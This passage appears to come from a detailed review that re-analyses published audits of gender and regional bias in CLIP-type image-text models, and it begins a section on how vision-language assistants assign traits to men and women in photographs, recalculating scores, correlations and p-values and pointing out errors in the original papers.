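| Region | Men, masculine words | Men, feminine words | Women, masculine words | Women, feminine words | Published difference |
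|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Asia and North Africa | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| East Asia | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Western Europe | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| North America | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| South Asia | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| South-East Asia | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
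| Latin America | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Mandal and colleagues found that the difference is largest in West Asia and North Africa and in South Asia, and close to zero in Europe, North America and East Asia. They report a correlation of −0.84 between the difference and the Global Gender Gap Index, which rates how equal women and men are in each country. They suggest that inequality in a society may affect how web pages from that region depict men and women, and that CLIP may have learned its bias from such pages.

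### Recalculating the scores

West Asia and North Africa and South Asia have the same published difference, but for opposite reasons. In West Asia and North Africa, the pictures of women match the ten words better:

men: 0.96 + 0.86 = 1.82

women: 0.98 + 0.94 = 1.92

difference: |1.82 − 1.92| = 0.10

In South Asia, the pictures of men match them better:

men: 0.97 + 0.90 = 1.87

women: 0.92 + 0.85 = 1.77

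difference: |1.87 − 1.77| = 0.10

Neither result says whether masculine words lean toward men and feminine words toward women. The stereotype contrast does. Both lists have five words, so totals work as well as averages here:

West Asia and North Africa: (0.96 − 0.98) − (0.86 − 0.94) = −0.02 + 0.08 = 0.06

South Asia: (0.97 − 0.92) − (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.00

North America: (1.00 − 0.94) − (0.96 − 1.00) = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10

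The same steps for all nine regions give the following results, where a plus sign means that the words match pictures of men better:

| Region | Masculine words, men minus women | Feminine words, men minus women | All ten words | Stereotype contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.02 | 0.10 |
| West Asia and North Africa | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| East Asia | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
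| South-East Asia | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Western Europe | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Eastern Europe | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Latin America | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| South Asia | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0.00 |

North America moves from last to first when the regions are ranked by the difference between their masculine-word and feminine-word scores instead of the sum. There, masculine words match pictures of men better and feminine words match pictures of women better, so the two scores almost cancel out in the sum. South Asia moves from joint first to last because pictures of men match both kinds of words better by the same amount, which makes the difference zero.

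Mandal and colleagues write that masculine adjectives are more similar to pictures of men and feminine adjectives to pictures of women. Masculine adjectives fit this pattern in six of the nine regions, and feminine adjectives in eight. Both fit it in five regions: North America, Latin America, East Asia and the two European regions. The thesis describes the pattern more cautiously than the original paper, as potential stereotypical bias.

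They also report that pictures of women from East and South-East Asia have higher similarities with "caring", "elegant" and "delicate", and suggest that CLIP may have picked up a Western view of Asian women as more feminine. The totals for all five feminine words only partly support this. Women score higher than men on these words by 0.07 in South-East Asia and 0.05 in East Asia, but the gap is largest in West Asia and North Africa, at 0.08.

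CLIP may treat South Asian men and women differently even though the region's contrast is zero. Mandal and colleagues tested the same pictures with five male-dominated occupations, such as "mechanic", and five female-dominated ones, such as "midwife". The contrast for these words is 0.15 in South Asia, close to North America's 0.16 and far above Western Europe's 0.05. On another list of ten positive and negative words, such as "smart" and "fraud", South Asian women scored 0.09 higher than the men in total, although the men scored 0.10 higher on the ten masculine and feminine adjectives. A region's score therefore depends heavily on the words, and one list isn't enough to establish how biased CLIP is toward people from that region.

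### How far the totals can be trusted

The totals are given to only two decimal places. If the researchers rounded them correctly, each could be off by up to 0.005, and a contrast calculated from four of them could be off by up to 0.02. North America's contrast would then lie between 0.08 and 0.12, South Asia's between −0.02 and 0.02, and Western Europe's between 0.02 and 0.06. Rounding probably wouldn't change North America's place at the top or South Asia's at the bottom, but it could change the order of the regions in between.

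Two published differences don't match the totals they come from. East Asia's totals give 0.04 instead of the published 0.02, and North America's give 0.02 instead of 0.00. Rounding probably doesn't explain this, because nearly all four totals would have to be off by the maximum amount in the right direction.

Some totals may also be wrong. An appendix to the paper lists the average for each positive and negative word, so the totals for those words can be checked. Most are within about 0.01 of the sum of their five averages. But for Western European women, the averages for the five negative words add up to 0.928, while the printed total is 0.90. This error raises Western Europe's summed difference for the positive and negative words from 0.04 to 0.07.

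For women from West Asia and North Africa, the cosines for the negative words add up to 1.024, but the printed total is 1.00. Across the three sets of words, 19 of the 108 totals are exactly 1.00 and none is higher. The totals may have been capped at 1, perhaps because a single cosine cannot exceed 1, although a sum of five can. If so, North America's true contrast is at least 0.10 before rounding, because both of its capped totals count toward the stereotype, and South-East Asia's is at most 0.05. A cap would therefore strengthen the finding that North America ranks first.

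The number of pictures adds more uncertainty. Suppose that a picture's average similarity to the masculine words minus its average similarity to the feminine words has a standard deviation of 0.012 within each gender. With 70 men and 70 women, the margin of error for one region's contrast is:

1.96 × √(0.012²/70 + 0.012²/70) ≈ 0.004 per word, or 0.020 for totals of five words

The margin for the difference between two regions is √2 times as large, or 0.028. West Asia and North Africa (0.06) would then be indistinguishable from Western Europe (0.04), even without rounding. The true margin could be larger or smaller, because Mandal and colleagues published averages rather than scores for individual pictures. With so few words, a few unusual adjectives can also change a region's contrast.

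It is unclear which model they tested. They call the image encoder "ViT-L/32", but OpenAI released no CLIP model with that name. Its transformer models are ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and two versions of ViT-L/14. The most likely candidate is ViT-B/32, which the thesis lists for a related experiment with a picture set of the same size and design. Mandal has made the pictures for the nine-region audit available, so other researchers could repeat the calculation with a known encoder and publish the score of every picture.

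### The correlation with gender equality

The index comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report* (2022). It combines 14 indicators of economic opportunity, education, health and political power, and a score of 1 would mean full parity. Mandal and colleagues used the score of the country they searched from, or the average if there were two:

| Region | Search location | Index score, 2022 |
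|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | United Kingdom | 0.780 |
| North America | United States | 0.769 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Kenya, South Africa | 0.756 |
| Latin America | Mexico, Colombia | 0.737 |
| South-East Asia | Indonesia | 0.697 |
| West Asia and North Africa | Egypt, United Arab Emirates | 0.676 |
| South Asia | India | 0.629 |
| East Asia | Hong Kong | not listed |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | not covered |

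The 2022 report has no score for Hong Kong or Russia, and Mandal and colleagues don't explain what they used instead. With so few data points, the choice affects the correlation. Using mainland China's score of 0.682 for Hong Kong and the European average of 0.766 for Russia gives a correlation with the published differences of about −0.75 instead of −0.84.

Part of their interpretation also conflicts with the table. They count East Asia among the regions with high equality, but China ranks 102nd of 146 countries and Japan 116th. They describe Sub-Saharan Africa as low on the index, and the World Economic Forum does give the region an average of only 0.679. But the audit's two countries from the region score much higher, and South Africa's score of 0.782 is higher than the United Kingdom's.

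The seven regions with known scores are enough to check whether the correlation concerns stereotypes:

| Measure | Correlation with the index, seven regions |
|---|---|
| Published difference | −0.85 |
| All ten words, men minus women, with the sign | −0.16 |
| Stereotype contrast | +0.40 |

The correlation is strong only when the difference scores are taken as absolute values. South Asia, where men score higher, and West Asia and North Africa, where women score higher, then both have a score of 0.10, and both are at the unequal end of the index. With signed scores, the two regions have the most extreme scores in opposite directions, and the correlation almost disappears.

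The positive correlation for the contrast is far too uncertain to show that CLIP stereotypes people more in countries with greater equality. With seven points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with a strong positive relationship, a moderate negative one or none.

The original correlation might still reflect a real pattern. In the less equal countries of this small sample, the pictures of men and women tended to differ more in how well they matched the ten words overall. Different kinds of photographs could produce that result even if masculine words were not linked to men.

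Some of the published p-values are wrong as well. The p-value of a correlation r between n pairs of values follows from:

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

Two of the paper's p-values are too small by a factor of about ten, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. For the positive and negative words, a correlation of r = −0.62 across nine regions gives t ≈ −2.09 with seven degrees of freedom. The two-sided p-value is then about 0.07, not the printed 0.007, so the correlation is not significant at the usual 5% level. For the occupations, r = −0.78 gives a p-value of about 0.013, not 0.0012. For the adjectives, the calculation gives 0.005, close to the printed 0.003.

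### What pictures from a regional search can show

The same CLIP model scored all the pictures, using the same English words. A difference between two regions can arise because Google returned different kinds of pictures or because CLIP responds differently to people who look as if they come from those regions, and the audit can't separate these two causes.

Search results vary with language and location. In an earlier experiment, Mandal collected faces from searches for five occupations in the nine regions and used an image-recognition network to measure how different they were. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated, the average difference was 0.980 for pictures from the same region and 0.989 for pictures from different regions. The gap is small, but pictures from different regions were less alike for every occupation.

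Search engines also depict men and women differently. *Representativeness and face-ism* examined Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex, using searches such as "person" and "intelligent person". It measured how often women appeared and how much of the picture the face took up compared with the body. Of 24 comparisons, 13 showed a significant disadvantage for women, 4 for men, and 7 showed no significant difference. If a search returns close-ups of men and full-length pictures of women, the pictures of women contain more clothing for CLIP to respond to. The results differed between search engines, so a regional comparison made with Google might give different results with Baidu.

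Researchers can study these depictions without CLIP. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* describes searches for "person" in 37 countries, each in the main local language. The researchers calculated the ratio of men to women in the first 100 results and compared it with the Global Gender Gap Index. This tests more directly whether search results reflect inequality, because a person can check each picture and the method uses no trait words.

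Searches that include trait words can also reveal stereotypes. In *Competent Men and Warm Women*, Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017) compared the people in Bing's results for "person" with those for queries that included a trait. According to the summary in Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), searches for warm traits such as "kind" returned women more often, while searches for agentic traits such as "assertive" returned men. Here the stereotype is in the search results, whereas Mandal and colleagues searched only for "man" and "woman" and used CLIP to match traits to the images.

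A regional search can't show what people in a region believe about men and women, because Google chooses the pictures and some may come from advertisements or foreign websites. The search also can't show how CLIP would treat ordinary people from the region, who may look quite different from the people in the top 70 results.

Results for single words can still be informative. The average cosine for "terrorist" was 0.242 for women from West Asia and North Africa and 0.194 for women from Western Europe, a difference of 0.048. Women from West Asia and North Africa also scored higher on the other nine positive and negative words, but only by 0.011 on average, which leaves about 0.037 that a general offset can't explain. Men from the region also scored 0.032 higher on "terrorist" than Western European men.

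Mandal and colleagues suspect that headscarves contribute to this result. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a model's output. For a picture of two women and the question "Who is the terrorist?", it highlighted the woman in a hijab more strongly than the other woman. The question presupposes that one of them is a terrorist, and a single picture is weak evidence. A stronger test would edit many photographs so that the same woman appears with and without a headscarf.

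### The same pictures in ten languages

Another approach keeps the pictures the same and changes the language of the words. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, did this with three multilingual versions of CLIP and ten languages, from English and Spanish to Xhosa. They used about 11,000 FairFace portraits, with equal numbers for each combination of race and gender, and a second collection, PATA. The texts included pairs such as "photo of a trustworthy person" and "photo of a untrustworthy person". Because every language is tested on the same faces, differences in smiles or clothes can't explain why one language has a larger gap than another.

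The ranking of languages still depended on the image collection. With the model NLLB-CLIP, the gap between men and women on communion words was largest in Slovenian on FairFace, but on PATA it was largest in Spanish, and Slovenian ranked sixth of the ten languages. An average over all ten would also have hidden large differences between them.

However, the sizes of the gaps are unreliable. The paper defines its score as the relative difference between two groups' average cosines, so NLLB-CLIP's score of 0.28 for Spanish would mean that one gender's average was 28% higher than the other's. For comparison, the UTKFace gap that Hausladen and colleagues measured with the original CLIP was about 2%. One of the scores for race is 17.27, which is hardly possible with this formula, so the researchers probably calculated something else. The text also gives NLLB-CLIP a gender gap of 2.58 for crime-related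 labels in English, but the results table lists 0.07 for gender and 2.58 for race.

Translation is another weakness. Al Sahili and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model translate the sentences and checked only a few of the results. A translated adjective may be more flattering than the original or apply mainly to one gender. Grammar can also affect the scores. The Spanish word "persona" is feminine even when it refers to a man, so adjectives describing it take their feminine form. If the vision-language model associates feminine endings with women, all such sentences may match pictures of women better. The stereotype contrast cancels this shift if it is equally large for masculine and feminine adjectives.

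### What a valid comparison requires

Comparing regions first requires a score that measures the same thing in every group. For stereotypes, that score is the contrast, published with its two halves and their signs. WEAT effect sizes can mislead because they divide the contrast by a standard deviation that can vary between groups. Suppose two regions both have a contrast of 0.020 per word, but the word-level differences within each list have a standard deviation of 0.010 in one region and 0.020 in the other. The effect sizes are then 1.41 and 0.89. Using the same standard deviation for all regions avoids this problem.

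The pictures must be comparable between regions as well as between men and women. Suppose a smile raises a picture's match with the feminine words by 0.01 more than its match with the masculine words. If women smile 30 percentage points more often than men in one region's pictures, but equally often in another's, the first region's contrast is higher by 0.003 per word, or 0.015 for totals of five words. That is most of the difference between the scores for Eastern Europe and for West Asia and North Africa. Researchers can match the pictures by expression, framing and clothing, or edit the same photographs to show people from different groups. If the claim is about search results, however, they should use the pictures as the search engine returns them and name the search engine, the language and the date.

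A claim about local stereotypes also requires words rated locally, instead of the same English adjectives everywhere. If both the pictures and the language change from region to region, either could have caused a difference in scores. A better design tests every set of pictures with every language, so that the two effects can be separated.

To show that regions differ, researchers must compare their gender difference scores with each other. Separate tests for each region can't show this, because a score can be significant in one region and not in another even when the two scores are almost equal. Nine regions form 36 pairs, so testing every pair requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Each region also needs enough images for a reliable score. Resampling the adjectives would show whether the ranking of regions depends on a few of them.

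Nine regions are far too few to reliably link the scores to an index of gender equality. If the true correlation were 0.40, researchers would need about 47 countries for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. They would also have to use index scores for the same year, decide in advance how to handle missing countries, and account for neighboring countries often sharing a language and many of the same websites.

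## Which adjectives CLIP-type models give to men and to women

The nine-region audit used ten adjectives chosen in advance. Other audits give CLIP-type models hundreds of words and identify which best match pictures of men and which best match pictures of women. The most consistent result is that words about ambition and power match pictures of men better than pictures of women. The evidence on warm or caring words is much weaker, partly because some audits contain figures that contradict each other.

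### OpenAI's labels for members of Congress

Radford and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2021, using photographs of members of the US Congress. CLIP recognized the gender of every member correctly. The researchers then gave it two lists of labels, one of 300 occupations and one of all the labels that image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs.

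As in any zero-shot classification, CLIP divided 100% among the labels on the list. The researchers counted a label only if its share exceeded a threshold, and they tried thresholds of 0.5% and 4%. At most 25 labels can have 4% each, but up to 200 can have 0.5%. Because CLIP multiplies cosines by 100, a label with 4% has a cosine only ln(8)/100, or about 0.021, higher than a label with 0.5%. That small step changed the results considerably:

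| List | Threshold of 4% | Threshold of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Both: "lawmaker", "legislator", "congressman" | Women: "nanny", "housekeeper"; men: "prisoner", "mobster" |
| Labels from the three services | Women: "brown hair", "blonde"; men: "executive", "doctor" | Women: still mostly appearance; men: "suit", "tie", "necktie" |

With the second list and the higher threshold, CLIP seems to label women by their looks and men by their jobs. It gave only four occupations to women more often than to men: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". With the lower threshold, the labels that distinguished men were also about appearance, and CLIP now gave "executive" to both men and women. But the appearance labels typical of women were still uncommon among men. *Evaluating CLIP*, a second OpenAI paper from 2021, describes the same kinds of labels, according to a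 summary by Girrbach and colleagues.

Most of these labels are jobs, clothes and hair colors, not character traits. Some are also correct, for example when the photograph shows a suit. The bias is in which features CLIP labels, since many of the congressmen presumably had brown hair too.

### One of 308 adjectives for each picture

Mandal and colleagues gave CLIP character traits to choose from. They used the 308 personality adjectives described earlier and 1,260 pictures from Google searches for "man" and "woman" in nine regions. For each picture, ViT-B/32 picked the adjective that matched best. These were the most common labels, in order:

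| Men | Women |
|---|---|
| meek | feminine |
| bitter | insecure |
| knowledgeable | patient |
| conservative | conservative |
| skeptical | modest |

"Feminine" made up 30% of the women's labels, which is about 190 of 630 pictures.

Mandal and colleagues see traditional ideas of gender in these lists, but the fit is looser than they suggest. They connect "knowledgeable" and "skeptical" with a male stereotype of intellect, "feminine" and "modest" with social approval, and "insecure" and "patient" with neuroticism. Patience is hardly a sign of neuroticism, though, and "conservative" is fourth on both lists. The two most common labels for men are "meek" and "bitter". Meekness is close to the opposite of the assertiveness that people associate with men, and Hausladen and colleagues use "meek" as one of their words for low agency.

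"Feminine" has the same flaw as "boyish" because it names a gender. The list also contains "masculine", but that word is not among the top five for men, so CLIP seems more likely to match women than men with a word for their gender. This is a real difference in how CLIP describes the two groups, but it isn't a stereotype about character.

A popular label can also distort the results for all the others, because each picture gets only one. Suppose the average cosines for two of the adjectives were as follows:

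| | "meek" | "feminine" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of men | 0.240 | 0.215 | meek |
| Pictures of women | 0.245 | 0.250 | feminine |

In this example, "meek" matches women better than men, but only men get it as a label because "feminine" matches women even better. We can't tell from the counts whether this happened in the audit. Repeating the test without "feminine" and "masculine" would show which traits CLIP assigns to those 190 women instead.

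The labels for West Asia and North Africa are mixed. CLIP chose "knowledgeable" for 22 of the 70 men and 2 of the 70 women, which fits a traditional stereotype, but it also chose "cowardly" for 12 men and only 4 women. The most common label for women was "modest" (19 pictures), and "conservative" came third (10). Both words can describe clothes, so CLIP may have been responding to headscarves or long dresses.

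Mandal and colleagues also suggest that the women's labels may be more stereotyped because they are more unevenly distributed. The skewness of the label counts, a measure of how lopsided they are, was 5.66 for women and 2.56 for men. But skewness depends only on the counts. If one label is more common than 34 others, and those 34 are all equally common, the skewness is:

(35 − 2) / √(35 − 1) ≈ 5.66

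The value is the same whether the dominant label is "feminine", "ambitious" or "tall", so a high value shows that a few labels dominate, but not that they are stereotypes.

### Comparing the labels with gender words

Mandal and colleagues measured the size of the bias by applying WEAT to the labels. The two target sets were the more common half of the men's labels and the more common half of the women's. The attributes were words for men, such as "he" and "father", and words for women, such as "she" and "mother".

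The test compares words only with other words, so its score doesn't measure how well any adjective matches pictures of men or women. The pictures only determine which adjectives go into which set. "Feminine" is naturally close to "she", so this one word raises the score even if the other adjectives carry no stereotype.

The size of the score is also uncertain, because the paper's text and table give different figures. In the text, Mandal and colleagues report an effect size of 0.21 for the adjectives and say the bias is not strong. Their table gives 0.937 for the same comparison, which would be large on the scale they use. For occupations, the text gives 1.96 and the table 1.472. In both the text and the table, the men's labels are closer to male words.

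### "Ambitious" and "bossy"

Hamidieh and colleagues scored each word separately, so one word's score did not depend on the others. Their list, So-B-IT, has 374 words, 77 of them about behavior. They took words from earlier studies of bias and added suggestions from the language model GPT-3.5, keeping about 40% of them. They put each adjective into the sentence "a photo of a … person" and compared it with face photographs from FairFace. The score is the single-category WEAT effect size, which gives the gap between men and women in standard deviations.

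They tested four models. The first was the original CLIP, ViT-B/32. OpenCLIP is a larger model that its developers trained on an open collection of web pictures. FaceCLIP learned from pictures of faces, and DebiasCLIP is a version that its developers altered to reduce gender bias. These are the words that OpenCLIP matched most strongly with each gender, with their effect sizes:

| Category | Men | Women |
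|---|---|---|
| Appearance | handsome (1.19) | pretty (0.68) |
| Behavior | ambitious (0.53) | bossy (0.60) |
| Education and employment | rich (0.62) | underrepresented (0.21) |
| Criminal justice | terrorist (0.75) | abnormal (0.02) |
| Portrayal in media | barbaric (0.43) | sassy (0.71) |
| Occupation | delivery man (0.95) | princess (1.09) |

"Delivery man" and "princess" name a gender, and English speakers usually call men "handsome" and women "pretty", so the behavior words "ambitious" and "bossy" are better evidence of a stereotype. "Ambitious" describes agency, and women who show agency are often criticized as "bossy".

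"Abnormal" was the criminal-justice word closest to women, and it scored only 0.02, so practically the whole category leans toward men or toward neither gender. This agrees with the OpenAI audit, in which CLIP gave crime-related labels to men more often than to women.

Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that CLIP associates positive behaviors with men and negative ones with women. But "ambitious" and "bossy" are the two most extreme of 77 words, and two words are too little evidence for such a general claim. The crime words are evidence against it, as is the finding by Hausladen and colleagues that flattering words lie slightly closer to women on average. Settling the question would require comparing the averages for all the flattering and all the unflattering behavior words.

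The original CLIP also links "ambitious" and "rich" more strongly with men in every racial group, so the result for "ambitious" is not unique to OpenCLIP. It fits the synthetic-face experiment, where words such as "powerful" clearly separated men from women. The FairFace photographs show only faces, so a boardroom in the background can't explain the result, although differences in expression or lighting might.

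DebiasCLIP had smaller gender gaps, but the improvement was uneven. The gap between men and women shrank most among White people for "ambitious" and "rich", but it grew among Middle Eastern people for "terrorist". Some of these changes may not come from the debiasing, because DebiasCLIP divides pictures into smaller patches than the version of CLIP Hamidieh and colleagues compared it with.

### What a moderate effect does to a search

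Hamidieh and colleagues also calculated the normalized entropy of each word's 100 best matches, where 1 means an even split. They published the gender results as category averages, but the effect sizes give an idea of what to expect for single words.

Suppose a collection has 80,000 pictures, half of them of men, and the scores for each gender are normally distributed with the same spread. With the effect size of 0.53 for "ambitious", a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman about 65% of the time, but about 87 of the 100 best matches would show men, which gives a normalized entropy of about 0.56. For "bossy", about 90 of the top 100 would show women.

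Real scores may not follow a normal distribution, so the actual numbers could be quite different. The calculation still shows why someone using image search might see a strong stereotype even when most individual scores differ little.

Across the four models, gender imbalance was by far the largest for occupations, so searches for behavior words returned a more even mix of men and women than searches for occupations. OpenCLIP had the most gender bias overall and DebiasCLIP had the least. OpenCLIP and the original CLIP differ in both size and training data, so this comparison can't show which of these differences explains the gap in bias between them.

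### Agency and communion in ten languages

All these tests used English words, but Al Sahili and colleagues tested three multilingual models with agency and communion words in ten languages. The agency words included opposites such as "powerful" and "powerless". Two of the models, M-CLIP and NLLB-CLIP, pair CLIP's image encoder with a multilingual text encoder. The third, CAPIVARA-CLIP, is an open multilingual model further trained on machine-written captions in several languages.

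Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that all three models have more gender bias than English-only CLIP, and that languages with grammatical gender make every kind of bias worse. Their figures don't establish either claim for trait words. The English results appear in two tables, which contain the same numbers under different headings. These are the gender gaps on FairFace:

| Model | Agency, first table | Agency, second table | Communion, first table | Communion, second table |
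|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CLIP | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| NLLB-CLIP | 2.58 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| CAPIVARA-CLIP | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | not listed | 0.15 | not listed |

In the first table, the multilingual models have larger gaps than the original CLIP on agency and smaller gaps on communion, but the second table shows the reverse. The original CLIP's scores are also doubtful. Its gender gaps on FairFace and PATA are identical to two decimal places for all three kinds of words and both versions of the model. Two different collections of faces are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set of scores is probably a copying error.

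The paper's formula defines the score as the relative difference between average cosines, but many of the numbers are also too large for that. The researchers may instead have compared how often each group received a label. For example, rates of 1.9% and 0.1% would give a score of 18, close to the highest in the tables (18.13, for race).

The claim about grammatical gender fails even if the second table is correct. NLLB-CLIP's communion gap on FairFace averages 0.26 in Spanish, French and Slovenian, which have grammatical gender, compared with 0.12 in Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, which don't. But CAPIVARA-CLIP's averages are 0.28 and 0.40, so its gap is larger in the languages without grammatical gender. On PATA, each model's difference is in the same direction as on FairFace.

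The languages with large gaps on FairFace are mostly not the ones with large gaps on PATA. For the trait words in NLLB-CLIP and CAPIVARA-CLIP, the correlations between the two collections range from −0.08 to 0.35, and with only ten languages, none is distinguishable from zero. The formula also discards the sign, so the scores can't show whether the models match "powerful" more with men or with women.

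The audit provides no reliable estimate of the gender gap on agency or communion words in any of the ten languages. Its design is still sound because it uses the same faces and equivalent words in every language. Repeating it and publishing the cosine similarity for each word would provide that estimate.

### Newer image-text models

Hirota and colleagues used their list of adjectives and occupations to compare three sizes of CLIP with two later designs, SigLIP and CoCa. For each word, they retrieved the 1,000 best-matching images from collections with equal numbers of men and women.

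Equal numbers of images of men and women are important for such a test. In an early experiment that Girrbach and colleagues summarize, gender-neutral searches on COCO photographs returned about 6.4 men in every 10 pictures. COCO contains many more pictures of men than women, so an unbiased search could produce a similar result.

The scores below are averages of MaxSkew, which is 0 for an even split:

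| Model | COCO-gender | FACET | MIAP | PHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.126 | 0.160 | 0.204 | 0.180 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.143 | 0.172 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| SigLIP | 0.153 | 0.176 | 0.245 | 0.206 |
| CoCa | 0.132 | 0.177 | 0.208 | 0.200 |

SigLIP has the highest score on three of the four collections and is a close second on FACET. Its lead is clearest on MIAP, where its score of 0.245 corresponds to about 64% of the results showing the favored gender, compared with 61% for ViT-B/32. Scores are harder to compare across collections because the balanced versions of COCO-gender and MIAP contain only about 3,000 pictures. The top 1,000 results are therefore about a third of each, which limits how lopsided they can be.

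Objects in the scene don't explain SigLIP's lead. When Hirota and colleagues blacked out a tenth of the objects, SigLIP's scores changed by only 3% to 7%, and it then had the highest score on all four collections. The background matters more. Blurring it slightly put ViT-B/32 just ahead of SigLIP on PHASE. Results for a single adjective can change even more. After a slight blur, only one of SigLIP's ten best matches for "a photo of an unkind person" was still in the top ten.

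These scores mix adjectives with occupations, and Hamidieh and colleagues found much more gender imbalance for occupations. SigLIP may sort people by gender more strongly than the original CLIP does, but the scores don't show which gender each word favors. For example, they don't show whether SigLIP matches "kind" with women or "violent" with men.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is a larger comparison of 194 models, including 15 versions of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP. In one task, the models had to decide whether celebrities in pictures had blond hair. The researchers sorted the pictures into four groups by gender and hair color and recorded each model's accuracy on its worst group, which was usually blond men. Low accuracy on that group suggests that a model uses gender to guess hair color.

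In 26 comparisons where only the model's size differed, the larger model did better on a standard object-recognition test 25 times, but did worse on this measure of gender-dependent mistakes 16 times. Hair color is visible and has a correct answer, so these results don't show which character traits SigLIP 2 matches with men or women.

### The pattern across models

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* reports that, across 131 CLIP models with 55 designs and 26 training datasets, the choice of dataset was the strongest predictor of bias and the design made little difference. Results for one CLIP model may therefore not apply to another with the same design but different training data. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that the amount of social bias in CLIP also depends on the data researchers use to measure it.

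The link between men and agency is the best-supported result for traits because it appears in both the original CLIP and OpenCLIP, and with both real and synthetic faces. Words about crime and threat are also matched more to men, so men get unflattering words as well as flattering ones.

The results for women are less consistent. CLIP labeled congresswomen by their hair and chose "feminine" for almost a third of the women in the 308-adjective audit, but those labels concern looks and gender, not character. OpenCLIP also links looks to men, associating "handsome" with men more strongly than "pretty" with women. In the nine-region audit, the five feminine adjectives matched women better in eight regions, but only "caring" clearly describes warmth, while "elegant" and "delicate" can describe how someone looks. These audits therefore give only weak evidence that the models reproduce the other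 half of the traditional stereotype, that women are warmer and more caring than men.

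## Asking assistants whether the person in a picture has a trait

CLIP-type models match words about ambition and power more closely with men than with women. When researchers ask vision-language assistants about similar traits, the assistants instead tend to give unflattering words to men, including words associated with women in old books. They give flattering words to women somewhat more often than to men.

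Much of the evidence comes from *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, a study of 22 open assistants with 1 to 34 billion parameters. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are old as of late 2026. Smaller tests cover some newer models.

### The probability of "yes"

An assistant writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Anyone with a copy of the model can read these probabilities, so each question yields probabilities as well as an answer.

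In the study of 22 assistants, each prompt contained a photograph, a question such as whether the person shown has the quality of being honest, and the options "yes", "no" and "unsure", labeled A, B and C. The score for the photograph is the probability of the letter next to "yes". The gap for an adjective is the word-level difference with these probabilities in place of cosines:

gap(w) = mean p(yes | m, w) − mean p(yes | f, w)

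If a model is asked whether the person in a picture is "caring", and the mean probability of "yes" is 0.70 for men and 0.76 for women, the gap (men minus women) is −0.06, which means "yes" is six percentage points more likely for women.

An assistant may favor the letter A regardless of which option it labels, so the 648 versions of the prompt listed the options in different orders. The third option was sometimes "cannot tell" or "don't know".

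A gap in percentage points is easier to interpret than a difference in cosines, but its size depends on how often the assistant answers "yes" overall. Suppose the odds of a "yes" are 1.5 times as high for women as for men. If the probability is 0.50 for men, it is 0.60 for women, a gap of ten points. If it is 0.02 for men, it is about 0.03 for women, a gap of about one point. An assistant that rarely answers "yes" for "cruel" will therefore show a small gap on that word even if the association is strong. Comparing odds instead of probabilities avoids this problem.

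Companies generally don't reveal these probabilities for commercial models, but researchers can count the answers instead. When the researchers did this with the 22 assistants, the most one-sided traits and their order hardly changed. Counting misses some differences, for example when an assistant always answers "no" but with less certainty for men.

### Twenty traits and 5,000 pictures

The researchers took 1,000 pictures from each of five sets, half of perceived men and half of perceived women. Two of the sets were FairFace photographs, one with narrow margins around the face and one with wide margins. The other three came from MIAP, PATA and PHASE, which show more of the body and the surroundings. They left out children and teenagers. They also used another assistant, InternVL2-40B, to estimate the probability that a picture showed a recognizable job, and discarded pictures with a probability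 above 0.25. This removed about half of PATA.

They chose ten flattering and ten unflattering adjectives. These were the five that leaned most toward women, and the ten that leaned most toward men:

- **Women:** friendly, creative, enthusiastic, generous, passionate.
- **Men:** irritable, stubborn, arrogant, moody, humble, greedy, wise, lazy, unreliable, selfish.

All five of the women's words are flattering, while eight of the men's ten are unflattering. "Humble" and "wise" are the exceptions.

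The researchers counted a gap as significant if its p-value was below 0.001. With 20 traits, chance alone would produce an average of 0.02 significant gaps per assistant. The main text reports significant gaps on more than 65% of the traits for every assistant, but an appendix gives more than 60% for all but MobileVLM-1.7B, which had them on about 15%, or three of the 20 traits. That model is one of the smallest, and it often failed to put its probability on the three option letters. Bunny-8B and BakLLaVA had the highest rate, 95%.

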